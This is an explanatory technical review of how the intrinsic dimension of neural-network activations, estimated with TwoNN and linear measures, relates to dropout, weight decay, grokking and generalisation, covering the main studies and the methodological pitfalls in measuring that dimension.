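# Intrinsic dimension of activations as a sign of generalisation: dropout, weight decay and grokking

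## Regularisation, delayed generalisation and the dimension of activations

A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, called activations, at every layer. Over a whole dataset, a layer's activations form a cloud of points in a space with one axis for each unit, and the cloud often lies close to a surface of far lower dimension. The intrinsic dimension of the activations is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on that surface. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022), in *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*, found that dropout and weight decay, two standard ways of restraining a network during training, lower the intrinsic dimension of the last layer's activations. They also found that it drops abruptly when a network, late in training, begins to answer correctly on data outside its training set. Low intrinsic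 dimension might be a sign that a network will do well on new data, part of the reason it does well, or a side effect of things that help for other reasons.

### Training data and new data

A classifier is a function from inputs to labels, for instance from photographs to the words "cat" and "truck". Training adjusts the network's weights, which are its numerical parameters, to reduce a loss that measures its error on a training set of labelled examples. Practitioners keep two other sets of examples out of training. They use a validation set to choose settings such as the amount of weight decay, and save a test set for a final measurement. Small experiments often have no separate test set, and then "validation accuracy" and "test accuracy" both mean the share of held-out examples that the network gets right.

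A network generalises to the extent that it is right on examples it did not train on. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the standard definitions for philosophers. The empirical error is the fraction of training examples that the classifier gets wrong. The true risk is the probability that it misclassifies a fresh example from the same source. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two. Nobody can compute the true risk directly, because the distribution of examples is unknown, so researchers estimate it from accuracy on held-out data.

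Zero training error doesn't determine a network's error on new data, because many functions fit the same training examples but differ on other inputs. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* using CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. One convolutional network, Inception, reached 100% training accuracy in every configuration they tried. Its test accuracy was 89.05% with random cropping of the images and weight decay, 85.75% with neither, and 9.78%, about the same as guessing, when they trained it on random labels. A plain fully connected network also fitted the true training labels perfectly, but its test accuracy was only 52.39%. Batch size can also affect test accuracy. In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), networks trained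 with batches of 32 and 2,048 examples differed by 2.25 percentage points in test accuracy, though all had perfect training accuracy.

Training accuracy cannot rank such networks, so researchers look for a proxy, another measurable property that varies with generalisation. Simplicity is the traditional candidate, and Brown and colleagues appeal to Occam's razor in proposing the dimension of activations as a measure of it. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out a difficulty with such appeals. Classical theorems connect good generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of models, meaning roughly how few patterns of labels the class can fit. These theorems do not cover the simplicity of one trained model, so the link between the dimension of activations and generalisation has to rest on experiment.

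### Layers and activations

A basic layer takes the vector y that the previous layer produced, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector b and applies a simple nonlinear function f to each entry:

y′ = f(Wy + b)

The entries of y′ are the layer's activations for that input, one for each unit. So a layer of 128 units maps each input to a point in 128-dimensional space, and 10,000 validation images give a cloud of 10,000 points. These points move as training changes the weights. Layers in modern networks are more complex than this formula, but they also turn an input into vectors.

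Most work on dimension and generalisation concerns the last layer before the output. Only one linear step separates this layer from the network's scores for the possible labels, so the network must already represent its inputs there in a way that lets weighted sums pick out the right label.

### Weight decay and dropout

Regularisation is any change to training that is meant to improve results on new data rather than fit the training data more closely.

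Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient of the loss f on a small batch of examples and moves the weights θ a short way against it, with a learning rate α that sets the length of the step. Weight decay shrinks the weights at the same time. In the form that Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, take as the original one, the update is

θ ← (1 − λ)θ − α∇f(θ)

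Weight decay removes a fraction λ of every weight at each step, so a weight shrinks exponentially towards zero unless the gradient keeps restoring it. Many programs instead add a penalty, (λ′/2)‖θ‖², to the loss. Its gradient is λ′θ, so a step of SGD with learning rate α becomes (1 − αλ′)θ − α∇f(θ), which is the same update when λ′ = λ/α.

The equivalence does not hold for Adam, a popular optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. When the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient too, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than the others. Loshchilov and Hutter removed the decay from the loss and applied it directly to the weights, so that they all shrink at the same rate. This is called "decoupled" weight decay, and the version of Adam that uses it is AdamW.

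In PyTorch, a widely used software library, *AdamW* shrinks each weight at every step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay coefficient. At a learning rate of 0.001, even a coefficient of 1 removes only 0.1% per step, so a weight with no gradient would still have about 37% of its size after a thousand steps. Coefficients from two studies are therefore comparable only if the learning rates are known.

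At each training step, dropout sets each activation in a chosen layer to zero with probability p, independently of the others, and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.5, an activation of 2 becomes either 0 or 4, and its average remains 2. After training, activations are neither dropped nor rescaled. PyTorch's *Dropout* uses this convention, so a larger p means stronger dropout. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, used p for the probability of keeping a unit and rescaled the weights at test time instead, so p = 0.8 is light dropout in their notation but heavy dropout in PyTorch's.

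The rationale for dropout, which sets random units to zero during training, was that a unit that cannot count on any particular other unit being present has to be useful in many combinations. Such units should hold up better on new data than groups that work only together. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, dropout cut the test error of a standard network from 1.60% to 1.35%. For the study of dimension, the rationale matters less than the fact that dropout is switched off after training. If a network trained with dropout has low-dimensional activations when dropout is off, there are no random zeros during the measurement to explain them, so the change must lie in the weights.

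Networks can generalise without dropout or weight decay. When Zhang and colleagues trained Inception on CIFAR-10 without random cropping, adding weight decay raised test accuracy only from 85.75% to 86.03%. With random cropping, adding it lowered accuracy slightly. Other factors must therefore account for much of how well networks generalise.

### Intrinsic dimension

A circle in the plane has ambient dimension two and intrinsic dimension one. Each of its points has two coordinates, (cos t, sin t), but the angle t alone determines the point. The definition of intrinsic dimension is local because the angle returns to its starting value after a full turn, so it is a continuous coordinate on any arc but not on the whole circle.

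*Diffusion Maps is not Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) uses the example of a rectangular sheet, 60 units long and 10 wide, rolled loosely into a spiral in three-dimensional space. Each point has three coordinates, but two numbers, its distances along and across the sheet, are enough to locate it. Counting the straight directions in which the points spread out gives a dimension of three, because the roll has height, width and depth, while measuring only within small patches, where the sheet is nearly flat, gives two. The two estimates may also differ for activations, because the surfaces they lie near may be curved too.

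The manifold hypothesis is the assumption that real data lie on or near a surface of low dimension. The equation for this surface is unknown, so researchers estimate its dimension from a finite number of points. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) examines how noise, curvature and sample size affect the estimate. Brown and colleagues use TwoNN, which needs only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. The last-layer dimension is the estimated dimension of the activations in the last layer before the output, computed on validation data unless a study states otherwise.

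Two other quantities have similar names. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) introduced the intrinsic dimension of an objective landscape, which is the number of random directions in the space of weights that training needs to find a solution. This number is about 750 for one digit classifier with 199,210 weights. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) made the concept rigorous. *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Birdal, Lou and colleagues, 2021) relates generalisation to the fractal dimension of the path that the optimiser traces through the space of weights during training.

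### Grokking

Validation accuracy usually improves along with training accuracy and levels off soon after it. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported cases in *Grokking* where validation accuracy stayed near chance long after the network had fitted its training data, then rose to nearly 100%. They called this grokking.

Their tasks were small tables of arithmetic, such as division modulo 97. Here x/y is the number z from 0 to 96 for which y × z leaves the same remainder as x when divided by 97. For example, the entry for 5/3 is 34, because 3 × 34 = 102, which leaves a remainder of 5. The entry for 10/6 is also 34, because 6 × 34 = 204, which leaves a remainder of 10. With x running from 0 to 96 and y from 1 to 96, the table has 9,312 entries.

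The network isn't given any of this arithmetic. It receives each number as an arbitrary symbol and each equation as a string of five symbols, and it must predict the last one. It can store the answer to 5/3 as an isolated fact, which doesn't help with 10/6, or its weights can come to carry out something equivalent to division, which gives the right answer to both. To distinguish the two cases, Power and colleagues trained on a random half of the table and used the rest for validation. Their network was a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with two layers, a width of 128 and about 400,000 parameters outside its embeddings. It therefore had more than eighty parameters for each training equation, which is ample for memorising them.

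Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy barely improved before step 100,000 and took almost a million steps to become nearly perfect. Validation loss rose for most of the plateau, which is ordinarily a reason to stop training.

The million-step run used Adam without weight decay, to show how late generalisation can begin. On a second task, composing permutations of five objects, the network needed less than half as much training data with AdamW and a weight decay coefficient of 1 as with most of the alternatives, including light dropout, within a budget of 100,000 steps. Weight decay therefore strongly aids generalisation on these tasks, but grokking can occur without it, and any explanation that relies on weight decay alone must account for the million-step run.

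The delay in generalisation also depends on the share of the table in the training set. For the permutation task, when that share was between 25% and 30%, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the median time to 99% validation accuracy by 40 to 50%, while the time to fit the training data hardly changed. With much more data, validation accuracy lagged less behind training accuracy. The grokking step is the first step at which held-out accuracy passes a chosen threshold, which was 99% here but differs in other studies.

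In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) later induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found grokking on addition modulo 97 only within a narrow range of weight decay; too little or too much prevented generalisation. The million-step run without weight decay suggests that what counts as too little depends partly on the network and on how long it is trained.

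### Three views of the falling dimension

Brown and colleagues regard low last-layer dimension as a useful sign of generalisation, so that if two networks fit the training data equally well, the one with the lower dimension should, up to a point, do better on new data. *How to Tame Grokking* (2026) treats a fall in dimension as helping to cause generalisation, and therefore as something one can manipulate. A third view is that low dimension is only a by-product of regularisation and the algorithm the network has learned, and does not itself contribute to generalisation.

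All three are consistent with dimension and generalisation often moving together, but they differ in what they predict when regularisation is fixed. If dimension is a useful sign of generalisation, it should still separate better networks from worse ones when all of them have the same dropout and weight decay, whereas if it is only a by-product of regularisation, it should lose most of its correlation with generalisation. Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, where differences in training settings confounded the correlation between the fractal dimension of the optimiser's path and generalisation.

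The studies also differ on timing, which matters because a cause cannot come after its effect. Brown and colleagues saw the last-layer dimension drop at the same time as validation accuracy rose. In *How to Tame Grokking*, the dimension collapsed before generalisation on every task and architecture. In *Less is More* (2025), the dimension of the training data's activations rose for the first few thousand steps, then fell in the runs that grokked and stayed mostly flat in the two that did not. These studies measure different quantities, and their estimates may track some feature of the activation cloud other than dimension, such as how tightly its points cluster. Even if the dimension reliably fell first, the fall and the generalisation could share a cause. Interventions are therefore better evidence of causation, and *How to Tame Grokking* reports that a penalty on the dimension of the activations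 could hasten, delay or suppress grokking.

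## How the dimension of activations is estimated

Studies of dimension and generalisation estimate dimension in two kinds of ways. Brown and colleagues, like *Less is More*, estimate it from the distances between neighbouring points in the activation cloud, whereas *How to Tame Grokking* uses the variance of the whole cloud. The two kinds of estimate can differ for the same activations, even with unlimited data.

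### TwoNN

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced TwoNN in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. The method relies on volume growing faster with distance in higher dimensions. Doubling the radius of a d-dimensional ball multiplies its volume by 2^d, so in high dimensions most of the volume lies near the edge, and a point's two nearest neighbours tend to be almost equally far from it.

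Take one point, with its nearest neighbour at distance r₁ and its second nearest at distance r₂. Suppose that the surface has dimension d, and that out to r₂ it is nearly flat and the points have a constant density ρ. A ball of radius r has volume ωr^d, where ω is the volume of the ball of radius one. The first neighbour marks off an inner ball and the second marks off a shell around it, with volumes

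v₁ = ωr₁^d and v₂ = ω(r₂^d − r₁^d)

Let v₁ be the volume searched outwards from a point before reaching its nearest neighbour, and v₂ the additional volume searched before reaching the second nearest. If the points are scattered independently with density ρ, v₁ and v₂ are independent and each exceeds a value v with probability e^(−ρv). Given v₁, the probability that v₂ is more than x times as large is e^(−ρxv₁). Averaging this over v₁ gives 1/(1 + x), which does not depend on ρ.

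Now let m = r₂/r₁. Then v₂/v₁ = m^d − 1, and putting this in place of x gives m^(−d) as the probability of a ratio larger than m. The cumulative distribution, which is the probability of a ratio no larger than m, is therefore

F(m) = 1 − m^(−d)

On a line, half of all points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as their nearest, compared with only about one point in a thousand in ten dimensions.

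Taking logarithms turns the formula into a straight line through the origin with slope d:

−log(1 − F(m)) = d log m

Facco and colleagues compute the ratio m for each of the N points, sort the ratios, and use i/N as the value of F for the i-th smallest. They then plot −log(1 − F) against log m and fit a line through the origin, whose slope is the estimated dimension. They leave out the largest 10% of ratios because a few outlying points can change the slope a lot. For one 20-dimensional cloud with many outliers, the estimate was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the largest 10%. Trimming hardly changes the estimate for well-behaved data, and for a rolled-up sheet it stayed at 2.01. Brown and colleagues also use the straight-line fit.

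The alternative is maximum likelihood, which picks the d that makes the observed ratios most probable. The probability density of a ratio is d·m^(−d−1), so the log-likelihood of N independent ratios is N log d − (d + 1) Σ log m. Setting its derivative with respect to d to zero gives

d = N / Σ log m

Suppose five points have the ratios 1.02, 1.05, 1.10, 1.20 and 1.50. Their natural logarithms are 0.020, 0.049, 0.095, 0.182 and 0.405, which add up to 0.752, so the estimate is 5/0.752, or about 6.65. The largest ratio contributes more than half of the sum, and without it the estimate would be about 11.6. The straight-line fit has to omit that ratio because F = 1 there, which makes ln(1 − F) infinite. The other four ratios give a slope of about 9.1.

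Five points are far too few for a reliable estimate. In *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) replace N by N − 1 to remove a small bias, and derive a standard error of about d/√N for the corrected estimate. With 10,000 validation images, that is about 1% of the estimate. The calculation treats the ratios as independent, but they are not quite independent because points share neighbours. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), who applied TwoNN to the layers of image classifiers in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, say this makes little difference in practice. Noise, curvature and uneven density are more serious sources of error.

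The median ratio gives a quick way to read these numbers. Half of the ratios lie below the median, so setting F = 1/2 yields

d = log 2 / log(median ratio)

Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, gives the same formula for the case of a single observed ratio. A median ratio of 1.044, which means that a typical point's second neighbour is 4.4% farther away than its first, corresponds to a dimension of about 16. A median of 1.085 corresponds to about 8.5, so roughly halving the dimension raises the median by only a few per cent. These two dimensions are close to the average lowest last-layer dimensions that Brown and colleagues recorded in networks that did not grok and in networks that did, respectively. At a dimension of 100 the median would be only 1.007. High dimensions are therefore hard to tell apart, and Ansuini and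 colleagues treat estimates above about 20 as lower bounds.

### Sample size and scale

TwoNN measures dimension at the scale of the gaps between neighbours, and that scale shrinks as the sample grows. Facco and colleagues illustrated this with 50,000 points on a plane, with very slight noise added in 20 directions. Samples of about 1,000 points gave an estimate of 2. In larger samples, neighbours were so close that the noise affected which points were nearest, and the estimate rose.

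To address this, they repeat the estimate on random subsamples of different sizes and look for a range of sizes over which the estimate stays level. For 1,032 images of the handwritten digit 2, the estimate levelled off at 13.4 for subsamples of 300 to 500 images but was higher for the full set. Ansuini and colleagues ran the same check on the layers of an image classifier and found the estimates stable over a wide range of sample sizes.

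Gride, a newer estimator from Denti and colleagues, changes the scale at which dimension is measured without discarding data. It uses the distances to farther neighbours, such as the 20th and 40th, instead of the nearest two. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) found that Gride approached the true dimension of a noisy two-dimensional cloud faster than TwoNN applied to thinned-out data. However, the main studies of regularisation and grokking use TwoNN or a linear measure.

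### Local dimension

*Less is More* applies TwoNN around each point separately, because a single estimate for the whole cloud can hide differences between its parts. The points are the last-layer vectors of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, such as words or, in arithmetic tasks, single symbols. The procedure takes M sequences of text, collects the vector of every token in them, removes duplicates and keeps a random sample of N vectors. It then finds the L nearest neighbours of each sampled vector within the sample and runs TwoNN on that neighbourhood. The usual summary is the mean of the N local estimates.

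For ordinary text, the researchers used M = 7,000, N = 60,000 and L = 128. For the grokking experiments, on addition modulo 197, they used all available sequences, at most 3,000 vectors and neighbourhoods of 64. These experiments require removing duplicate vectors, because two identical vectors have distance zero, which would leave the ratio undefined. Duplicates arise because the network processes each sum from left to right. The vector at the first number cannot depend on what follows, so the same 197 vectors recur at that position.

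Small neighbourhoods make each local estimate noisy. Under ideal conditions, the standard error is about 13% with 64 ratios and about 9% with 128, according to the formula of Denti and colleagues. Averaging over thousands of points removes much of this noise, but not all, because the neighbourhoods overlap. Some of the variation between tokens is probably real. In RoBERTa, a language model, the middle half of the local estimates on a set of dialogues ran from about 5.5 to 8, several times the spread that a 9% error would produce.

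The mean local dimension can differ from the TwoNN estimate for all the points together. If half of the points lie on a line and half on a sheet, the local estimates are about 1 and 2, and their mean is 1.5. TwoNN uses m, the ratio of a point's distance to its second nearest neighbour to its distance to its first. The expected value of log m is 1/d, so its average over all the points is about 0.75, and the maximum likelihood estimate is the reciprocal, about 1.33. Regions of low dimension lower this single estimate more than they lower the mean.

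### Participation ratio, spectral entropy and effective rank

The linear measures start from the covariance matrix of the activations. For a layer with n units, this n × n matrix records how each pair of units varies together around the mean. Its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ are the variances of the activations along n perpendicular directions, ordered from largest to smallest. Each direction's share of the total variance is pᵢ = λᵢ/Σλⱼ.

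The participation ratio, which *How to Tame Grokking* calls effective dimensionality, is

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² = 1 / Σpᵢ²

Spectral entropy treats the shares as probabilities and measures how evenly they are distributed:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, divide the entropy H by log n. The result is 0 when all the variance lies in one direction and 1 when every direction has the same variance. They apply this measure to the last layer before the output and require more data points than units, because with too few points some eigenvalues are zero regardless of what the network has learned. The effective rank, e^H, converts the entropy into a number of directions.

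If k directions share the variance equally and the rest have none, the participation ratio and the effective rank are both k. When the shares are unequal, the participation ratio is smaller, because squaring the shares gives the minor directions less weight. The normalised entropy also depends on the layer's width. A value of 0.6 means an effective rank of about 18 in a layer of 128 units, but about 42 in a layer of 512.

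These names do not have fixed meanings. *Effective Rank Analysis and Regularization for Enhanced 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2024), a computer graphics paper, defines effective rank using the singular values of a matrix, which for centred activations are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues are 9 and 1, the effective rank is 1.38 when computed from them and 1.75 when computed from the singular values 3 and 1, while the participation ratio is 1.22. Clark, Marschall and colleagues (2024), in *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks*, use "effective rank" for a quantity based on a participation ratio, and apply it to the connections between neurons rather than their activity. "Spectral entropy" is also ambiguous. Truong and colleagues contrast their measure with one that DeMoss and colleagues compute from the singular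 values of weight matrices. The two measures need not change together, since activations depend on the inputs as well as the weights.

### What each measure responds to

When many points are spread evenly around a circle, (cos t, sin t), the TwoNN estimate tends to 1 as the number of points grows, because the circle is almost a straight line near any one of them. The two coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1/2, so each accounts for half of the total variance and the participation ratio is 1/(1/4 + 1/4) = 2. The two estimates would still differ with more data, because the participation ratio counts straight directions and the circle, like the rolled-up sheet, is curved.

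Activations, like the circle, spread across more straight directions than their intrinsic dimension, which suggests that they lie on a curved surface. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, an image classifier, Ansuini and colleagues needed about 200 straight directions to account for 90% of the variance, but TwoNN gave a dimension of about 18.

| Cloud of many points | TwoNN | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
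|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Flat sheet, 10 long and 1 wide | 2 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Ten tiny, equally spaced discs | 2 | 9 | 9 |

The order is reversed for the flat sheet. The variance along its length is 100 times the variance across its width, so the participation ratio is barely above 1. TwoNN still gives 2, as long as the gaps between neighbours are much smaller than the width. With 10,000 points, the second neighbour is typically about 0.02 away.

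Stretching one coordinate by a large enough factor also lowers the TwoNN estimate to one, however many coordinates the surface has, as *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) points out. Ansuini and colleagues produced this effect with images of handwritten digits by adding a large random brightness to each image, the same for all its pixels. The estimated dimension fell from about 13 to about 3. A low estimate can therefore come from one large source of variation, such as brightness, that has nothing to do with which digit an image shows.

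The data in the third row of the table resemble the activations of a classifier that gathers each of ten classes into a tight cluster. The participation ratio depends almost entirely on the positions of the clusters, and ten equally spaced centres span nine directions. TwoNN depends on the shape of each cluster, because a point's nearest neighbours are nearly always in its own cluster. So if the clusters tighten during training, the participation ratio may move towards nine while the TwoNN estimate rises, falls or stays the same.

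Multiplying every activation by the same constant changes none of these measures, because the constant cancels in the ratio of distances and in the shares of variance. Weight decay can therefore lower the dimension only by changing the shape of the cloud of activations, not just its size.

### Last-layer dimension and peak dimension

In addition to the last-layer dimension (LLID), Brown and colleagues define the peak dimension (PID) as the largest TwoNN estimate over all layers of a network. They compute both on validation data.

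Their image classifier was ResNet-18, a convolutional network made of successive blocks. They measured the dimension of its activations after each stage at which the number of channels changes and again after the final averaging step. The peak is therefore the largest of a handful of measurements, and it always came after the first block. They took the LLID from the activations after the averaging step. In their two-layer transformer, they took it after the second layer's feed-forward part.

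### Choices that change the number

The result depends most on the layer, since estimates within one network can differ by a factor of ten, but it also depends on the form of the activations. A convolutional layer produces a grid of values for each channel, and Brown and colleagues flatten all the grids into one vector. With 64 channels on a 32-by-32 grid, the vector has 65,536 entries, and shifting an object sideways changes many of them. The averaging step before the output leaves one number per channel and removes most of the information about position. The peak and last-layer dimensions of ResNet-18 are therefore estimated from different kinds of vectors.

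Studies differ in the data they use. Brown and colleagues define their measures on validation data, *Less is More* used the training split for its grokking runs, and Ansuini and colleagues computed their last-layer estimates from about 2,000 training images. For the other layers, they took 500 images of a single category at a time and averaged the results over seven categories, so those estimates measure variation within a class rather than across the whole dataset.

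Because the estimate depends on scale, any two clouds being compared must have the same number of points. In a grokking experiment on division modulo 97, the full table has 9,312 equations, so training on 15% of them leaves about 7,900 for validation, while training on half leaves about 4,700. The two validation clouds would then differ in density unless the experimenter draws the same number of points from each.

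Measuring a transformer also requires choosing which token positions to sample. Each sum in *Less is More* has four tokens (a number, the operation sign, a second number and an equals sign), and the samples include vectors from all four positions. Only the vector at the equals sign directly yields the answer, so a change in the mean could come from the second number, where the network has not yet produced an answer.

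Most studies use Euclidean distance. Scaling every vector to length one first would discard differences in length and could lower the dimension by one. Facco and colleagues estimated the dimension of simulated configurations of an RNA molecule using two different distances and got about 9.5 and 8.5.

Dropout has to be off when the dimension is measured, as it normally is after training. Otherwise its random zeros would add variation in as many directions as the layer has units, and stronger dropout could raise the estimate through this noise alone.

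These choices are hard to match across architectures. The last hidden layer of a VGG network is a fully connected layer of 4,096 units, whereas a ResNet's is an average over positions in the image, so a gap between their last-layer dimensions may come from the averaging rather than from a difference in what makes them generalise. TwoNN uses only distances, so the number of units is not itself an obstacle. Ansuini and colleagues tested it on artificial data in a 100,000-dimensional space and saw no significant loss of accuracy. They compared fourteen architectures, using the same estimator and the same kind of images throughout, and also checked the pattern within single families of networks, where the last layers are more alike. *Less is More* is stricter, recommending that a model's mean local dimension be compared with its own starting value and that absolute values not be compared between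 architectures.

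## The view that a low last-layer dimension signals generalisation

Brown and colleagues expect networks with a lower last-layer dimension to generalise better than others that fit the training data equally well, because an explanation with fewer assumptions is more likely to capture patterns that recur. The dimension could predict generalisation even if lowering it did not improve accuracy.

### Fourteen networks trained on ImageNet

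Much of the early evidence comes from Ansuini and colleagues, who in 2019 examined fourteen publicly available classifiers (AlexNet, eight VGG networks and five ResNets) for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in about 1,000 categories. In the VGG networks and ResNets, the estimated dimension rose to between 100 and 120 within the first two-fifths of the layers, then fell to about ten at the output. In a VGG-16 with random weights, the dimension barely changed across layers, so training had raised it in the middle of the network and lowered it at the end.

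Ansuini and colleagues suggest that the early layers remove features such as brightness, which vary a lot between images but don't help identify the category. When they trained a small network on handwritten digits with random brightness added, the dimension rose over the first layers before falling. The dimension did not rise in this way with ordinary digits. Brown and colleagues attribute any rise to errors in the estimates, because a layer only transforms what it receives and cannot add true dimensions.

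In the last hidden layer, the estimated dimension ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet, although these layers have between 512 and 4,096 units. Networks with a lower dimension tended to make fewer errors on test images. Ansuini and colleagues measured top-5 error, the share of images whose true category is missing from the network's five best guesses. This error's correlation with dimension was 0.94 across all fourteen networks and 0.99 across the five ResNets. They estimated the dimension from training images alone, so they could have ranked the networks without test data.

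These are very high correlations, but the fourteen networks also differ in depth, width and design, and nobody had matched them for training accuracy. Over fifty trainings of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights, the correlation was −0.003, so the dimension did not help identify the most accurate network. Ansuini and colleagues thought the correlation was probably near zero because the fifty accuracies hardly differed, and concluded that architecture accounts for most of the differences in accuracy between well-trained networks.

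A network trained on shuffled labels can fit its training data only by memorising it. Ansuini and colleagues randomly reassigned the labels of the MNIST digits and trained their small network until it made no training errors. The dimension grew considerably in the second half of the network, whereas it had fallen from layer to layer with the true labels. At the output it almost reached ten, the largest value possible with ten output units. However, shuffling the labels also changes the task, because the network has to separate digits that look alike, and that alone could raise the dimension.

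In 2018, Ma and colleagues had already tracked the last-layer dimension during training. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) reports that they found it fell throughout training when the labels were clean. When some labels were wrong, it fell at first, then rose as the network began to overfit. Test accuracy moved in the opposite direction in both cases. One referee in the published NeurIPS (2019) reviews objected that the later findings on accuracy and shuffled labels had limited novelty because of this work.

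A rise in this dimension does not reliably indicate overfitting, though. In a VGG-16 that Ansuini and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the dimension of the last hidden layer fell early in training and then slowly rose again without substantial overfitting.

### Why fewer dimensions could mean fewer errors

Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, derived a formula that makes the connection plausible. Take a network that fits all N of its training examples perfectly, and let d be the dimension of its last hidden layer. The test loss is then at most proportional to

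K · N^(−1/d)

where K is the greatest rate at which the loss can change as its inputs change. The idea is that N points spread over a d-dimensional surface leave gaps whose width is proportional to N^(−1/d), so a new example typically lands about that far from some training example. At the training example the loss is zero, and it cannot grow faster than K times the distance.

With 50,000 training images, N^(−1/d) is 0.51 in sixteen dimensions and 0.26 in eight. Reaching 0.26 in sixteen dimensions would take 50,000², or 2.5 billion, images. Still, the formula cannot rank two particular networks, because it gives only an upper limit and its constant of proportionality may differ between them.

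In *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) bound the generalisation gap by a similar power of the sample size n, multiplied by the sensitivity of the later layers and the loss to small changes in the activations. A network with a low-dimensional layer can therefore generalise poorly if the layers after it are sensitive enough. At the output there are no later layers, and the dimension dominates the bound. But the output is the layer of label scores, one step after the layer where Brown and colleagues measure the LLID.

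A more serious problem with this argument is that the theorem applies to a sample independent of the trained network, which the training set is not. For an independent sample and a bounded loss, a standard inequality already limits the gap between loss on the sample and expected loss to a multiple of n^(−1/2), whatever the dimension. In large samples, this bound is tighter than the theorem's for any dimension above two. So the theorem does not yet explain why dimension should matter for the gap between loss on training data and loss on new data.

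### The CIFAR experiments

Brown and colleagues removed the differences in design by training only one architecture, ResNet-18. They trained it with 41 settings on each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and the harder CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes. For 25 of the settings they varied only weight decay, with coefficients from 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻² (1, 2, 5, 6 and 8 times each power of ten). For the other 16 they varied only dropout, placed between the network's blocks, with probabilities from 0.05 to 0.8 in steps of 0.05.

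Brown and colleagues trained each network for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) using SGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. They started the learning rate at 0.1 and divided it by five after epochs 60, 120 and 160. They randomly cropped and flipped the training images and rotated them by up to 15 degrees. After training, they ran TwoNN on the activations for all the validation images.

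The weight decay coefficients span a very wide range. If the coefficient multiplies the usual penalty, the largest value shrinks every weight by 0.8% per step at the initial learning rate, and the smallest shrinks it by 0.00001%. The largest value is 160 times the coefficient of 5 × 10⁻⁴ that Ansuini and colleagues used when they trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10.

The LLID fell on both datasets as either dropout or weight decay became stronger. The two regularisers work quite differently, so the drop is unlikely to be an artefact of either one.

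To relate dimension to generalisation as well as regularisation, Brown and colleagues compared the same networks by validation accuracy. Networks with a lower LLID tended to be more accurate, as did those with a higher PID, the largest dimension in any layer. Since the strength of regularisation affects both LLID and accuracy here, the correlation does not establish whether the LLID gives any information about accuracy beyond that given by the weight decay coefficient or the dropout probability.

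### Too much regularisation

Up to a point, stronger regularisation lowered the LLID and raised validation accuracy. Beyond that point, the LLID kept falling while accuracy got worse, so choosing the network with the lowest LLID from the whole range would have given an over-regularised one.

Training accuracy showed little or no sign of this. In their main text, Brown and colleagues describe it as perfect for all the networks, but in their abstract they describe it as near-perfect under excessive regularisation. This small difference matters a little because their claim concerns networks that fit the training data equally well.

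The PID did indicate excessive regularisation. It dropped rapidly, together with validation accuracy, soon after regularisation passed its best strength, and the drop was most marked on CIFAR-100. Brown and colleagues explain that the early layers have to extract a rich variety of features, which the late layers have to reduce to a simple representation. Moderate regularisation simplifies the late layers and does little harm, but excessive regularisation also makes the early layers' features less varied. They suspect that CIFAR-100 suffers more because telling 100 classes apart takes more varied features.

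They put this in terms of Occam's razor, which recommends the simplest of the *plausible* explanations. A network is simple if its LLID is low, and plausible if its training accuracy is high and its PID is high enough. A network that has lost its early features may have a very simple last layer, but it is no longer a plausible explanation of the images.

However, rich early features are a hypothesis, and the PID may not measure them reliably. In *Pre-processing and Compression* (2024), Konz and Mazurowski trained six VGG and ResNet architectures to tell pairs of classes apart in eleven sets of natural and medical images. The peak dimension was roughly double the dimension of the raw images, and the two had a correlation of 0.89 across datasets. A high peak may therefore mostly reflect varied data. The peak was also not always early. In the networks they trained on CIFAR-10, it came about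 two-thirds of the way through on average, whereas Brown and colleagues always found it after the first block.

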